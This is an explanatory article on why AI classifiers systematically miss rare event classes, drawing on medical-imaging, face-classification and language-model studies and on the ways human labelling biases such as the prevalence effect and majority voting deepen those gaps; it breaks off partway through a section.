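# Systematic blind spots in AI systems: rare event classes, skewed human overrides and the feedback between them

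## What a systematic blind spot is and where it can arise

A systematic blind spot is a type of case that an AI system gets wrong far more often than its average, and in the same direction each time. The systems covered here classify events, such as a bank's model that marks some payments as suspicious, a hospital's model that marks some scans as showing a fracture, or a filter that marks some requests to a chat assistant as dangerous. Such a model can score well overall and still miss nearly every case of one type of fraud or fracture.

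Most of the evidence comes from medical imaging, bail, child protection, policing, recommendation systems and chat assistants. In bail cases, a judge may see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Child protection staff may also see one when they screen reports about families. Police use forecasts to direct patrols, and developers train chat assistants partly on human ratings.

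In image recognition, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a set of images that share a concept a person would recognise, and on which the model does significantly worse than on the rest of the data. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) gives the example "tennis rackets without people". The images have to be grouped by something other than the model's errors, because a model fails on any group made up only of its errors. Suppose a model gets 90% of photographs of zebras with people right. Plumb and colleagues point out that a search method that returns only the other 10% could leave its user believing that the model never recognises such photographs.

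Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter test for agents that learn to act in a simulator. A situation counts as a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in even one of the real situations that look identical to the agent. One costly error is enough, whatever the rate. For a system that sorts thousands of events a month, some errors are certain, so a definition based on rates is more useful. (The MIT Media Lab hosts a set of cards that use "AI blindspots" for oversights in a development team's workflow, which is a different subject.)

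### The terms and a running example

An *event class* is a kind of case the system must recognise, such as one type of fraud, fault or illness. Its *prevalence* is its share of all events. The *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of real cases of a class that the system or a person fails to flag. Doctors more often quote sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless events that the system or person flags.

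An *override* is a human decision that replaces the system's recommendation. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the data its developers next train it on.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A model screens 100,000 events a month, of which 2,000 are harmful, 1,900 in a common class A and 100 in a rare class B. The events might be payments, with A an everyday fraud and B an unusual one, but the arithmetic is the same for other kinds of events. The model flags 5,000 events for human review.

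| | Events | Prevalence | Flagged | Not flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1,900 | 1.9% | 1,805 | 95 | 5% missed |
| Class B | 100 | 0.1% | 20 | 80 | 80% missed |
| All harmful events | 2,000 | 2% | 1,825 | 175 | 8.75% missed |
| Harmless events | 98,000 | 98% | 3,175 | 94,825 | about 3.2% false alarms |

### Why an average score hides a failing class

The overall miss rate is a weighted average, and the weights are the classes' shares of the harmful events. Class A makes up 95% of them and class B 5%:

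0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 80% = 4.75% + 4% = 8.75%

Class B therefore has little effect on the overall miss rate. If the model missed every B event, the rate would rise only to 9.75%. If it caught B as reliably as A, the rate would fall to 5%. Plain accuracy, the share of all events that the model sorts correctly, is even less sensitive, because the 98,000 harmless events far outnumber the harmful ones. Accuracy is 96.65%, and reducing class B's miss rate from 80% to 5% would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

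The overall miss rate can also stay the same while the rare class gets worse. If a new version of the model misses 4% of class A instead of 5%, it catches 19 more A events. If it also misses 19 more B events, for a total of 99 out of 100, the overall miss rate is still 8.75%, and comparing the two versions on that rate alone would show no difference.

A milder version of this happens in real data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the test set by location and appearance. The model missed 1.9% of fractures overall but 8.9% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the cases. By those rates, cervical fractures were roughly 7 of the 12 or so that the model missed.

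In their more worrying chest X-ray example, a model had to recognise a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Its score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for ranking every sick patient above every healthy one and 0.5 for guessing. The model scored 0.87 overall, close to the published result that it reproduced. It scored 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on the untreated patients, who were in the most danger. Because 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on treated patients.

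A common class can also be a blind spot if its labels are bad enough. In a third dataset, of limb X-rays marked only "normal" or "abnormal", the same team found that degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, but the model scored only 0.76 on it, against 0.91 overall. The disease's visual signs were subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal. Metal hardware made up just 11% of the abnormal cases, and the model scored 0.98 on it.

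In all three datasets, the researchers could compute a separate score only because someone had later labelled the subclass. Filling in the class B row in the table above requires knowing about all 100 B events, and an operator usually doesn't. Without such labels, current standard practice is to break the results down by recorded attributes such as age and sex, according to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025). That will expose class B only if B correlates with one of those attributes.

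### Random error, one-off failures and deliberate trade-offs

Most classifier mistakes are not blind spots. If the 175 misses in the example were spread randomly across harmful events, class B would have about 9 of them in a month, and between 3 and 15 in most months. It actually has 80, which is far too many to be due to chance.

Mistakes that come from skewed training data tend to cluster in this way. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a model trained on only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly in training, so the model may learn only colour. In that case, it will label every white dog a cat with high confidence. If a team sends only the model's uncertain cases to a human checker, the checker will never see these mistakes.

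A one-time failure is harder to classify, because telling a blind spot from an accident requires repeated failures and knowing how many chances to fail there were. Even if a model treats all harmful events alike, it has an 8.75% chance of missing a single event of a previously unseen kind, so one such miss is almost no evidence of a blind spot. Three misses out of three would suggest one, since the chance of that is about 1 in 1,500, but a team that checks a thousand small groups may well find one such coincidence by luck.

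The driverless taxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, show how difficult that second requirement can be. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the school district of Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases of the taxis illegally passing school buses. Waymo had recalled the software in December. According to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times, the US road safety regulator opened a query in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was fully deployed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The failure repeated, always in the same direction, but these are counts and not rates. Waymo's safety chief told a local station that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters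 a week, which would make the recorded violations a tiny fraction of the total. An "encounter" need not involve a bus with its red lights flashing, however, so his figure doesn't give a miss rate either. The case looks like a blind spot, but the public numbers are not enough to confirm it.

A blind spot also differs from a deliberate trade-off. A model of this kind usually produces a score, and its operators choose the cut-off above which it flags an event. A lower cut-off means fewer misses and more false alarms. The operators in the example may have only enough reviewers for 5,000 events a month and may therefore have accepted an overall miss rate of 8.75%, but nobody chose the 80% miss rate for class B. A bank, by contrast, might knowingly ignore frauds of under a few dollars because checking them costs more than the frauds do. Its error rates would look just like those of a blind spot,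 and only the record of the decision would distinguish the two.

### The operating cycle and where a gap can enter

A system of this kind runs in a cycle:

1. An event arrives, and the system records certain facts about it.
2. The model scores the event and flags it if the score is high enough.
3. A person accepts the model's recommendation or overrides it.
4. The organisation logs the recommendation, the human decision and, if it ever learns it, the true outcome.
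5. Developers retrain the model on the log, and the new version meets the next month's events.

A blind spot can start in the data, which may leave out what matters. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe a car trained in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. On the road it keeps driving beside an ambulance because it can't tell the ambulance from any other vehicle, and further training in the same simulator cannot help. In the version in *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* (Matheson, 2019), the car cannot distinguish an ambulance from a large white car. If the car behaves correctly in nine out of ten cases that look the same to it, a simple majority vote over the feedback would mark them all as safe.

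A shortage of examples causes problems at the scoring step. Some classes are also inherently hard. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) distinguishes this hardness from imbalance in the data. Developers can close gaps caused by imbalance if they know which subclass each example belongs to and use that information in training. Gaps caused by inherent hardness may remain even then.

A blind spot can also arise in the people who assist or review the system. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports federal investigators' preliminary findings on one of the Austin incidents, which happened on 12 January 2026. According to those findings, the car correctly stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended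 stop arms. Reviewers in the running example face a related difficulty, because they rarely see class B. Of the 5,000 events in their queue, more than a third belong to class A, while only 20, or one in 250, belong to class B.

The log records what people decide, which may differ from the truth. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a hypothetical example of two engineers to distinguish the two main causes of blind spots, too little data and biased labels. One engineer builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, and the problem shrinks when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts whether job candidates are suitable, trained on people's ratings of earlier candidates, and it rarely picks women. Collecting more data on women doesn't help him, because the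 new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones. Real systems have also used labels that were poor proxies for the truth. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used health algorithm that was meant to find patients with high needs but measured need by the cost of their care, and as a result favoured white patients over Black patients.

The log is also incomplete because nobody reviews the 95,000 events that the model did not flag. The 80 missed B events may therefore never get a correct label, a problem known as selective labels.

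Retraining connects the end of the cycle to its beginning. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision feeds back into. Some loops pass through the people affected by the decision. For example, speakers with a foreign accent may give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, which leaves developers with even fewer recordings of such speakers to train on. Other loops pass through the training data. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and police record crime only where they patrol. The AI Act text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page calls for developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after deployment to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

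A feedback loop does not always make an error worse. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and the users' clicks gradually corrected the estimate. In other cases the error grows from one round of retraining to the next, which is called amplification. Retraining creates no loop through the training data if every event enters the training set with its true label, regardless of what the model and the reviewer decided. In the running example, people review only the 5,000 flagged events, so the model's flags determine which events its successor can learn from.

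## How too few training examples lead a model to miss an event class

Suppose the developers in the running example train their model on one full month of events, all correctly labeled. This excludes the feedback loop and human error, and gives the model 100 examples of class B among 100,000 events. The model may still miss most new B events for any of five reasons, and more data helps with only some of them.

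### A small share of the training loss

Developers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters to reduce an average loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, where the loss on one example is −ln(p) and p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If 100 of 100,000 training examples belong to class B and all examples have equal loss, the class B examples contribute 0.1% of the average. An adjustment that lowers the loss on each class B example by 1 still raises the average if it raises the loss on each of the other examples by more than about 0.001.

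Training also runs in small batches. A random batch of 256 events has a 77% chance (0.999 to the power 256) of containing no B event, so about three in four adjustments to the model use no examples of that class.

The losses don't stay equal, though. Suppose the model has learned only how common each class is, and gives every event a probability of 98% for harmless, 1.9% for A and 0.1% for B. Its loss is then 0.02 on a harmless event, 4.0 on an A event and 6.9 on a B event. When these losses are multiplied by the number of events in each class, B accounts for about 7% of the total and A for 74%, so training will at first improve the model mostly on A. If the average loss on all other events later falls to 0.01 while B stays at 6.9, B's share climbs to about 40%. A small share of the loss therefore delays the learning of class B, but leaves the model with a lasting weakness on B mainly when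 training stops early or the model is too small to fit everything.

The length of the delay depends on the training method. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with a simple linear model, random inputs and class frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Plain gradient descent made less progress on the rare classes than Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter separately. When the inputs were nearly orthogonal, so that learning one example barely affected the others, gradient descent fitted rare and common classes equally fast, which shows that imbalance alone did not cause the problem.

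Evidence on model size comes from pruning, in which developers delete many of a trained model's parameters so that it needs fewer computing resources. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that image classifiers with radically different numbers of parameters had similar overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a narrow subset of images. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that when models for medical images were pruned, less frequent diseases generally lost accuracy earlier and lost more of it. This held across every dataset, model architecture and pruning method tested, although individual diseases departed from the pattern. The proposed explanation is that a model learns redundant features for common diseases but relies on fewer for rare ones, so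 pruning is more likely to remove a feature it needs to recognize a rare disease.

### The base rate and the wrong objective

A model can also extract everything there is to learn about class B and still miss it, because the evidence in a single event has to overcome the rarity of the class. Bayes' rule makes this exact. In odds form, for an event with recorded facts x:

P(B | x) / P(not B | x) = [P(x | B) / P(x | not B)] × [P(B) / P(not B)]

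The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often facts like x occur in B events than in other events. The second is the prior odds, which are 1 to 999 at a prevalence of 0.1%. For the probability of B to exceed 50%, the left side must exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 999.

Suppose a pattern occurs in half of all B events and in one of every 400 other events. Its likelihood ratio is 200, which most investigators would regard as strong evidence. If 100 of 100,000 events are B, the pattern appears in 50 B events and about 250 others, so an event with the pattern has a one in six chance of being B. Labeling all 300 "not B" makes 50 mistakes, while labeling them all "B" makes about 250. If the developers asked for the fewest mistakes, the model should label them all "not B" and miss the 50 B events.

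Those misses are correct answers to the wrong objective. Counting mistakes treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and few operators would agree to that. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss, C_FP the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that the event belongs to the class. Leaving the event alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

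p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm and a missed event cost the same, this gives a threshold of 50%. If a false alarm costs $10 of a reviewer's time and a missed B event costs $990, the threshold is 1%, and a likelihood ratio of just over 10 is enough to reach it. At these costs, flagging the 300 events with the pattern would waste $2,500 on false alarms and prevent $49,500 in losses.

The formula requires calibration, meaning that about one in a hundred events given a 1% probability of being B are in fact B. It also ignores limits on staff, and in the running example the size of the review queue sets the threshold in practice. Developers can also build the cost difference into training, either by reweighting rare examples or by logit adjustment, which shifts a model's scores according to class frequency.

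Lowering the threshold recovers many missed events only if they already score higher than most harmless events. If the 80 missed B events score no higher than harmless events, doubling the review queue to 10,000 would catch only about four more. If most of them score just below the threshold, the same doubling could catch nearly all 80. An operator can therefore use the missed events' scores to tell whether the model was given a badly chosen objective or failed to learn the class at all.

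### Too little variety among the examples

A large model trained for long enough may fit all 100 B examples and still fail on next month's, because the examples may not cover all the ways the class can appear. If 1% of B events follow a particular method, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none of them. The sample may be even less varied than its size suggests. If three fraudsters committed all 100 B frauds, the model could learn those three people's habits, and another thousand frauds by the same three would add little.

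A smaller but better chosen dataset can sometimes do as well as a large one. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, report that models trained on 20–40% of a curated dataset matched or beat models trained on all of it, particularly in the share of rare cases they caught. Their method favours examples on which the current model is uncertain or disagrees with human labellers. They attribute the result to removing redundant labels, which mostly repeat what the model has already learned from familiar cases. Klawa works for Figure Eight Federal, a labelling vendor, and the two are promoting their own method, so the percentages need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

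### Rare events that look like common ones

More examples cannot separate two classes when the recorded facts about them are identical. Suppose 80 of the 100 B events match 15,920 harmless events on everything the system records. All 16,000 must get the same score, and the best score for them is 80/16,000, or 0.5%, which is below even the 1% threshold calculated above. Ten years of data would make this estimate more precise but would not raise it. The operator needs to record something new about each event. The same was true of the simulated car that could not tell an ambulance from other vehicles.

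In other cases the facts differ, but the model fails to use the difference. Cook and Klawa give the hypothetical example of a rare surveillance aircraft, partly hidden on a desert airstrip, which a model labels as an ordinary cargo plane because that label is right for most similar images. More examples of the rare aircraft could help, because these images, unlike the identical events, contain enough information for a better answer.

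Large language models make a similar mistake with facts. According to *RPDR* (2026), which proposes a method for answering questions about rarely mentioned subjects, they tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones and present the result as true. Such an answer reads as fluently as a correct one, so users have little to warn them that it is wrong.

### Subclasses hidden under one label

In the calculations so far, class B had its own label. Often the only labels are "harmful" and "harmless". The loss then has no separate term for B, and the model can score well by learning the features that most harmful events share, which are mainly those of class A. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that affect how a model learns or performs. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours,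 which look different on a scan.

They predicted that four properties of a subclass would lead to poor performance: low prevalence, inaccurate labels, subtle visual features, and a spurious correlation such as the chest drains in the collapsed-lung example. Their experiments supported all four predictions, but the properties often occurred together in the same subclass, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The problem persists. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes failures that cluster in technical, anatomical or demographic subsets and often come from shortcuts, such as relying on marks left by one hospital's equipment.

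#### Gender Shades and what it was measuring

The best-known case involves software that labels faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They assembled official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. The products got between 87.9% and 93.7% of the faces right overall. Error rates by group were as follows:

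| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the photographs but between 61% and 72% of the errors. For women with the darkest skin type, MIT News reported error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% in two of the products, close to guessing. Differences in photograph quality between countries do not explain the gap. The South African members' portraits had consistent lighting and pose, yet Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women among them and made no errors on the other groups.

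Buolamwini and Gebru's study gives only indirect evidence that a group's scarcity in the training data causes errors, though commentators often cite it as proof. In two public test sets of the time, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first set. But the three companies whose systems the study tested had not disclosed their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru also cautioned that skin tone alone might not be responsible for the errors, and that it might go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in training.

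Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM (2018) followed this up in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They rebuilt an approximation of the dataset and tested a later version of IBM's product, which classified the gender of 82.5% of dark-skinned women correctly, compared with at least 98.5% of every other group. They then lightened only the skin in the photographs of the dark-skinned women. With their simpler method, the classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of the women. The classification changed from wrong to right for only 5 of the 212 women, or 9 with a second method that gave more realistic images.

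Hair did not fully explain the gap, although the product was right for 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. When the team cropped the hair out of the pictures and trained new classifiers on the faces alone, dark-skinned women still fared worst. Further analysis pointed to the shape of lips, eyes and cheeks, and to make-up, which the classifiers treated as strong evidence of a female face. The researchers published both the gap and the explanation, although the product was their own employer's.

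Scarcity may still be the cause, but if so, the training set probably had too few examples of a combination of facial features and make-up habits that correlated with skin type. Because the attribute that reveals a blind spot in an audit may not be its cause, a developer who added dark-skinned women with heavy make-up to the training set might make the data look more balanced but leave much of the gap in place.

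After the original gap was published, the companies updated their products and substantially reduced the errors, especially for darker-skinned women, according to a 2019 audit by Raji and Buolamwini described in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Other gender classifiers still have large gaps. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) describes tests of three of them on artificially generated faces. On one set of images, InsightFace was right for 84.8% of women generated as "happy" and 28.5% of those generated as "unhappy". DeepFace was right for 68.7% and 11.3%, while its accuracy on men was at least 98.5% for every attribute. Some of the errors may come from the image generator, since the "true" gender of an artificial face is only the one somebody requested. Even so, the large difference between happy and unhappy women shows how a classifier can fail on a subclass of a common class.

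### Rare facts in current large language models

Large language models train on so much text that a rare subject may still appear thousands of times. Studies from 2026 suggest that this has partly solved the problem of too few examples, at least for facts. The studies tested question answering, not event screening, so their results apply to event classes only by analogy.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that gets a fact wrong has failed to store it or has stored it but cannot retrieve it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly. The questions used two phrasings in each direction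 (for instance, from a band to the venue of its first show, and from the venue to the band).

The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages | Gap |
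|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

When the model could reason before answering, recall rose by 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones, which cut the gap to 12.5 points. Increasing model size mainly helped models encode more facts. Among Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall encoded facts made up a growing share of the errors.

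Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall depends on how closely a question resembles the text from which the model first learned the fact. This fits the account of variety above. A popular fact appears in many articles and wordings, while a rare one may appear in only a single sentence, so fewer questions about the rare fact resemble the training text. An assistant might therefore correctly describe a rare kind of fraud when asked about it by name but fail to flag an instance in a transaction log. None of these experiments tested this, but it would be easy to check.

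Wikipedia is a favourable source, because even its least-viewed pages cover fairly prominent subjects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) extends to much more obscure ones, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, on topics such as the founding years of small institutions and the work of little-cited computer scientists. Among 93 models with published sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. The gain was nearly 30 points in the fourth tier but only about 2 in the seventh, where the leading models scored 22–28%.

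Li also looked at whether newer models hold more facts than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had followed the trend for reasoning ability, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. This suggests that better training methods have helped small models reason more like large ones but haven't helped them store more rare facts.

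These numbers warrant caution, partly because Li is a single researcher at a startup. He scores a refusal to answer the same as a wrong answer, so a more cautious model appears to know less, and he attributes the falling scores of recent Claude Opus models mainly to refusals. He also sorts the questions into tiers by which of six reference models can answer them. The top tier consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro could not answer, so low scores there are partly a result of how the questions were chosen. The tiers measure difficulty for existing models, which correlates with rarity but is not the same thing. The trend with size is more trustworthy than any claim about a particular tier.

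Longer answers show a similar split by model size. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most factual model at every level of subject popularity, while the smaller Llama and Qwen models showed roughly a twofold gap between frequently and rarely mentioned subjects. Giving those smaller models Wikipedia search results made their English answers about rare subjects more accurate. A model that looks a fact up doesn't need to have stored it, so search may be the easiest remedy when a reliable source exists. A new type of fraud has no Wikipedia page for the model to find.

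These results suggest that scale has nearly closed the storage gap for facts of ordinary prominence. A sizeable recall gap remains, and reasoning before answering only partly closes it. The remaining gap is large for very obscure facts, and developers have so far narrowed it mainly by building bigger models. The evidence on languages is less clear. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, counts languages with little digital text as an area of rare knowledge, but it also finds that studies of rare knowledge use incompatible definitions and measurements. A model's score on rare facts in English is therefore a poor guide to how it handles a rare language.

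### Whether rarity alone causes a blind spot

If rarity were enough, a class's prevalence would predict its miss rate. The hip fracture data allow a rough check. In the test set of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the first four types below are locations along the upper thigh bone and the last two describe appearance, so a fracture can belong to one of each:

| Fracture type | Share of fractures | Missed |
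|---|---|---|
| Pertrochanteric | 50% | 0.3% |
| Subcapital | 26% | 1.3% |
| Cervical | 13% | 8.9% |
| Subtrochanteric | 5% | 4.3% |
| In several pieces | 26% | 0% |
| Subtle | 6% | 10.0% |

The two most common locations have the lowest miss rates, as expected if rarity leads to misses. The rarest location breaks the pattern, but its miss rate amounts to only about one fracture out of 29, so chance could easily have reversed the order. Appearance seems to matter at least as much as rarity. The model caught every fracture that had broken the bone into several pieces but missed one in ten of the subtle ones.

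The limb X-rays described earlier include clearer exceptions. Metal hardware was rare but easy to detect, while degenerative joint disease was common but hard to detect. Training on equal numbers of examples doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) cites a Pew Research Center study in which every model was trained on equal numbers of men and women but was still at least somewhat better at recognising one than the other.

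Rarity raises the risk of a blind spot but is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The pruning results and the recall gap for rare facts both show the higher risk, and across many classes the association with frequency is strong. For an individual class, distinctiveness is probably a better guide. Metal on an X-ray looks like nothing else in the picture, so a few hundred examples are plenty. The optimiser experiment also supports this, since rare classes lagged only when learning one example interfered with another. The next most useful guide is how many different forms the class takes compared with the number of examples. Label quality matters as well: the original labels had marked 85% of the hardware cases as abnormal, against 60% of the degenerative cases. Finally, a class is at risk if it lacks a cue that usually accompanies the label, as untreated collapsed lungs lack a drain.

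A developer can test the effect of rarity by changing it and holding the rest fixed. In the running example, this would mean discarding all but 100 of the 1,900 class A examples, retraining, and measuring the miss rate on new A events. If the rate rises from 5% to something near 80%, scarcity is enough to explain the misses on class B. If it rises only to 15%, most of the misses on B come from its resemblance to harmless events, its variety or its labels, and collecting another few hundred examples of the same kind probably won't help much.

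## How biased human labels and ratings teach a model to miss things

So far, the developers in the running example have trained on correct labels. In practice, people have to label each event, and their mistakes often lean in one direction. If labellers mark most class B events as harmless, a model that learns their labels perfectly will miss most of them too.

### The prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Medical training does not remove the effect. According to *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians reading mammograms missed cancers when 1% of cases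 had cancer, but found the same cancers when half did. In real screening, around 0.5% of images show cancer, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*.

Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for a miss. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person can tell targets from other items. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person requires before answering "yes".

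d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is one minus the miss rate, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. At c = 0, a labeller with a d′ of 2 misses 16% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of other items. At c = 1, she misses 50% of targets and raises false alarms on only 2% of other items, although she can tell targets from other items as well as before.

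A stricter criterion makes sense if the aim is to make few mistakes. The criterion that minimises total mistakes at prevalence p is ln((1 − p)/p) / d′. When 10% of items are targets, this is about 1.1 for this labeller, and she misses 54% of the targets. The model in the previous section missed class B for the same reason when its developers counted a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's decision criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that no target was present, while their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the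 roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, though, and it was the same for novices and professionals.

The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Labelling companies often check their workers by mixing in items with known answers and telling them how they did. If targets are as rare in those items as they naturally are, these checks may increase misses.

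Without feedback the effect can reverse. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that when blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested for both effects by asking 25 novices and 21 people with medical laboratory experience to pick out blasts, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. When blasts fell from 50% to 20% of the images, both groups became more reluctant to report them if they received feedback. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. The experts shifted less than the novices. But experts who started without feedback were reluctant from the start, perhaps because they brought the habit from work. Withholding feedback may therefore do little for labellers who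 already expect a class to be rare.

People are also more likely to miss a type of target when that type is rare. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data from millions of searches in a game where players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

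The review queue in the running example also mixes many A events with very few B events. Reviewers who adjust to how often each type appears, as the players seem to have done, could stay alert to A and still miss B. Professionals who decide whether to override a model's flags face the same pressure.

### Why adding labellers may not help

Labelling companies usually collect several judgements per item and take the majority answer. Majority voting works well when each labeller is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the rarity of an event breaks those conditions.

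Epping and colleagues began by reanalysing two laboratory experiments in which a total of 96 students classified images of white blood cells. The students knew what share of each block of images were blasts, and got no feedback after the practice rounds. Individuals missed 51.1% of the blasts when blasts made up 10% of the images. Epping and colleagues then drew seven judgements at random for each image, took the majority, and repeated this 100 times. In most conditions the majority made fewer misses and fewer false alarms than individuals did. At 10% prevalence, however, the majority missed more blasts than individuals did, and the miss rate rose as the number of votes went from one to seven. At 90% prevalence, the majority made more false alarms than individuals did, and the false alarm rate also rose with the number of votes.

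A short calculation explains why. If each of three labellers has a probability p of spotting a target, the probability that at least two of them spot it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that all three are right, and the second covers the three ways exactly two can be right. With p = 0.489, the sum is 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484, so the miss rate rises from 51.1% to 51.6%. Seven votes would raise it to 52.4%, and 101 votes to about 59%.

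The formula assumes that labellers are equally able and decide independently. Using one value of p for every target also assumes that all targets are equally hard. None of these assumptions holds exactly in a real crowd. When labellers share a bias, their mistakes are correlated, so extra votes improve or worsen the result less than the formula predicts.

Differences in difficulty are more troubling, because voting can then hide the harm it does. Suppose each labeller in the running example recognises 90% of class A events and 30% of class B events, whichever event it is. Applying the binomial formula to each class gives:

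| | One labeller | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A missed | 10% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Class B missed | 70% | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| All harmful events missed | 13% | 6.6% | 4.6% |

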